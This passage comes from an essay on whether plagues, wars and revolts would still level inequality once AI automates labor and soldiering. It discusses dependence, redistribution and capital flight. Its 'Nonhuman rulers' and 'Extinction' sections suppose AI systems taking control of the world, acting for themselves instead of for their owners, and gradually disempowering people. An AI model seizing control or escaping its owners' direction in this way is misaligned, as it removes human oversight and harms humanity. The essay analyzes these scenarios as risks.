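Another objection is that people will always want some things from other people, such as concerts and sports. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), Trammell shows that even a mild preference of this kind could keep labor's share of income high. Someone with warehouses full of machine-made goods would gain almost nothing from more of them but might still enjoy a concert. Trammell doubts that labor's share will stay high, partly because a concert takes up time that the audience could spend on much better machine-made entertainment.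 Arts, entertainment and recreation now account for only 1.1% of American output. A plague would kill audiences as well as performers, so performers' pay would rise mainly if the surviving owners spent some of their inheritance on performances.

According to *Let them eat Nvidia chips*, the economics writer Noah Smith argues that limited energy and computing power will leave some work to humans even if AI is better than people at everything. *On comparative advantage and AGI* replies that this does not guarantee enough jobs or a living wage. Horses still have some uses, but there are far fewer horses than before the car.

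### Rulers who can do without the population

Shocks also reduced inequality by giving ordinary people political power. *Liberalism Forever* (Goldstein and Salib 2026) describes a model by Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson in which the rich share their wealth to avoid a revolution. Suppose a society's income is 100 and the poor receive 20. A successful revolt would destroy 30 and give the poor the other 70, while a failed revolt would leave them with nothing. If a revolt has a one-in-five chance of success, it is worth 14 to the poor on average, less than the 20 they already have, so they don't revolt. If a lost war raises the chance to one in two, a revolt is worth 35, and the rich have to offer the poor another 15 to prevent it.

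The poor have reason to distrust that offer, because the rich could withdraw it once the danger had passed. The poor may therefore insist on the right to vote, which is harder to take back. In this model, a crisis levels incomes by temporarily making revolt more likely to succeed, and democracy makes the gain last. If robots and surveillance kept a revolt's chance of success near zero even during a crisis, the rich would have no reason to offer anything.

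Carvalho similarly argues that European elites gave up wealth and power in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries partly because riots and strikes threatened their safety and their factories. If AI did the work, a strike would no longer stop production. AI could also help governments suppress dissent, and it could distract people with almost unlimited virtual entertainment.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that states serve their citizens largely because they depend on them. Governments need taxpayers, so they have reason to educate people and help them prosper. They must also avoid antagonizing the population that supplies their soldiers and police. AI could weaken all of these forms of dependence at once, even if elections continued. If machines replaced soldiers, the conscription argument would also no longer apply, since there would be no conscripts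 to compensate for their sacrifice.

The nearest existing example of a government that needs little from its people is a state that lives on oil revenue. It can neglect most citizens while buying the loyalty of the army and other powerful groups. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) predicts the same of states that live on taxes from AI, but it overstates the case by claiming that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Saudi Arabia and Oman give their citizens free health care and many government jobs. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and still is. Oil money seems to allow a government to neglect its people without forcing it to. Oil states also still need human soldiers, so they cannot show what a government would do if it needed none.

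Goldstein and Salib doubt that revolt will become impossible, because technology may also put powerful weapons within reach of ordinary citizens. Trammell and Patel similarly suggest that people no longer needed for production might still have power if they could do enough damage. A commenter on their essay, who had worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*, replied that biological weapons threaten people much more than they threaten a state run by machines. Such a state would also have good reason to confine a population that could make them. And while a union can call off a strike once employers meet its demands, nobody can promise that everyone able to release a virus will refrain from doing so.

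*Let them eat Nvidia chips* argues that people would revolt or vote for redistribution long before anyone had a robot army. This is plausible if living standards fell visibly while soldiers and police were still human, but less plausible if most people became richer during the transition and noticed their loss of power only later, as Kulveit and colleagues fear.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes gradual scenarios such as Trammell and Patel's for assuming that technological progress continues without interruption. A catastrophe could interrupt it. Trammell and Patel cite an estimate that AI chips depreciate by 30% a year. If all of that were physical wear, only about a sixth of the chips would be left after five years without replacements. Governments and employers would then need people again, and labor scarcity and mass armies could level elites as they did in the past.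 The historical comparison is therefore weakest for disasters that leave the machines running, such as a pandemic or a coup, and stronger for a long war or a collapse of infrastructure.

### Voters who no longer need the rich

Democracies might still take wealth from the rich by choice. Many voters now tolerate large fortunes because they think capitalism produces growth. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* suggests voters may be less generous to "immortal unemployed plutocrats" once growth no longer depends on capitalism. Trammell and Patel also expect redistribution to become easier as long as democracy lasts. Very high taxes may now discourage people from working hard or starting companies, but they would not have that effect on an heir whose machines do all the work. People also tend to see inherited income as less deserved than wages.

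Scheve and Stasavage found that countries did not noticeably raise taxes on the rich after giving all men the vote. Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues, in *Democracy, Redistribution, and Inequality*, explain that the rich may gain control of a democracy, or that it may mainly serve the middle class. Either could happen in an automated economy, where the rich would have even more money to spend on politics.

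Owners could also move their wealth abroad. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal capital in two countries, one of which raises its taxes. If capital earns 5% a year and the investor puts all new investment in the other country, that country will have twice as much of the capital after around a decade. If capital earns 100% a year, this will happen within a year. Robot factories could go almost anywhere, since they would not need local workers. To prevent this, governments would have to agree on a common tax, but a country that refused might grow so fast that the others could no longer put pressure on it.

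A future war might help governments overcome this problem by leading them to regulate capital unusually tightly, as Britain and France did in the middle of the twentieth century. Governments could also act before any disaster. Milanovic (2026), in *Three types of literature regarding the world of AI*, proposes giving every citizen shares, which they could not sell, in the leading AI companies, or nationalizing the companies and distributing the profits. If a plague then struck, its survivors would include millions of owners, so the gap between owners and workers would matter much less.

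### Nonhuman rulers

Another difference would make elites less secure. Past conquerors often needed elites to help them govern, but an AI system that had taken control would not. It would therefore have no practical reason to treat a senator or an investor better than anyone else, although it might have been built to respect their property.

Carvalho considers colonialism the closest precedent for the worst outcomes of AI. Its effects on local elites varied with what the colonizers needed. The Spanish in Mexico relied on native nobles, but settlers in the American South wanted the land itself. In the 1830s, Georgia distributed Cherokee land to white settlers by lottery. Joseph Vann, one of the richest Cherokee planters, lost his estate, including his brick mansion, because the settlers had no use for a Cherokee elite. He took part of his fortune west and rebuilt it with enslaved labor.

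Vann had somewhere to go, as did the Roman senators who moved to Constantinople and the Russian nobles who moved to Paris. Holding property in several countries helped only because at least one of them stayed outside the disaster. If an AI system took control of the whole world, or a war destroyed every financial center, a rich family with second passports would have no safe country to move to.

In a fully automated economy, a family that lost everything might find it much harder to recover than such families did in the past. Russian professionals and the grandchildren of Chinese landlords seem to have recovered some of their position partly through knowledge and skills that nobody could confiscate. In the economy Trammell and Patel describe, almost all income comes from capital, so a talented child would have no way to earn a fortune. Expropriation could end a family's advantage permanently,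 as it rarely did in the past. Society would not become more equal if the new owners kept the property, since they would be just as hard to displace.

Human owners might lose their position even without expropriation. *capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* points out that most of the new wealth in an economic revolution comes from companies that existing owners cannot easily identify or buy into. Private firms already hold 19% of American corporate capital, up from 8% in 2000. Trammell and Patel expect this to favor rich investors, who can get into private deals. But if AI systems acted for themselves and understood the new companies better than any person did, even rich humans would struggle to find and invest in them.

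A commenter on the LessWrong essay objects that this assumes AI systems have interests of their own. If the systems reliably served their owners, the owners would have the best available information and advice. The commenter compares this to an industrial revolution in which many of the industrialists and workers were devoted to enriching the aristocrats. Whether AI systems serve their owners probably matters more to the elite than anything that protected past elites. The elite could be safer than any in history if they do, but otherwise its property may give it no protection at all.

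### Extinction

The comparison with historical leveling fails if AI causes human extinction, because the Gini coefficient is undefined when there are no people. Near-extinction would also make the coefficient meaningless. If only one billionaire survived, the Gini would be 0, the figure for perfect equality. If only the world's roughly 3,000 billionaires survived, the richest 1% would be 30 billionaires with no one to work for them and no market for their shares.

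Extinction would be equal in its outcome, because everyone would lose everything, but the years before it might be extremely unequal. Kulveit and colleagues describe how AI systems could slowly outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, until many could not afford necessities. People with capital could hold out longer than people without it, so inequality might be highest shortly before extinction.

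In his conversation with Green, Scheidel argued that weapons are now so lethal that a future war will either stay limited or destroy humanity. If so, the kind of war that killed tens of millions of people and left the survivors more equal can no longer happen. This probably leaves out wars in between. Two great powers could fight a long war without using nuclear weapons, or could use some and still leave billions of people alive. But Scheidel is right that more destruction does not always produce more leveling, because beyond some point it destroys the society in which anyone could be rich or poor.

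### The limits of so few cases

The elite lost a substantial part of its wealth or position in eight of the nine main historical shocks, all except the Italian plagues of the 1600s. Even if these nine were a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 52% to almost 100%. In fact, most were chosen because an elite fell, and they are not fully independent. The First World War helped bring about the Russian revolution, and the Second World War helped the Communists win in China.

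A longer list of past disasters would narrow that range, but the main problem would remain that none of them happened in an economy where machines could replace most workers and soldiers. The cases can show why labor scarcity or a mass army once mattered, but someone applying them to AI has to judge whether those reasons will still hold.

Goldstein and Salib warn against forecasts that ignore how institutions adapt, and they expect markets and democracy to adapt to AI too. Their example is Karl Marx, who saw capital accumulating and wages under pressure in the early industrial economy and predicted a crisis of capitalism. Wages instead rose far above their level in his time, and political power spread more widely. However, those institutions adapted while industry still needed workers and governments still needed soldiers. Marx's mistake is a good reason to distrust confident predictions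 of permanent inequality, but it is weak evidence that markets and democracy would protect people whose labor nobody needed.
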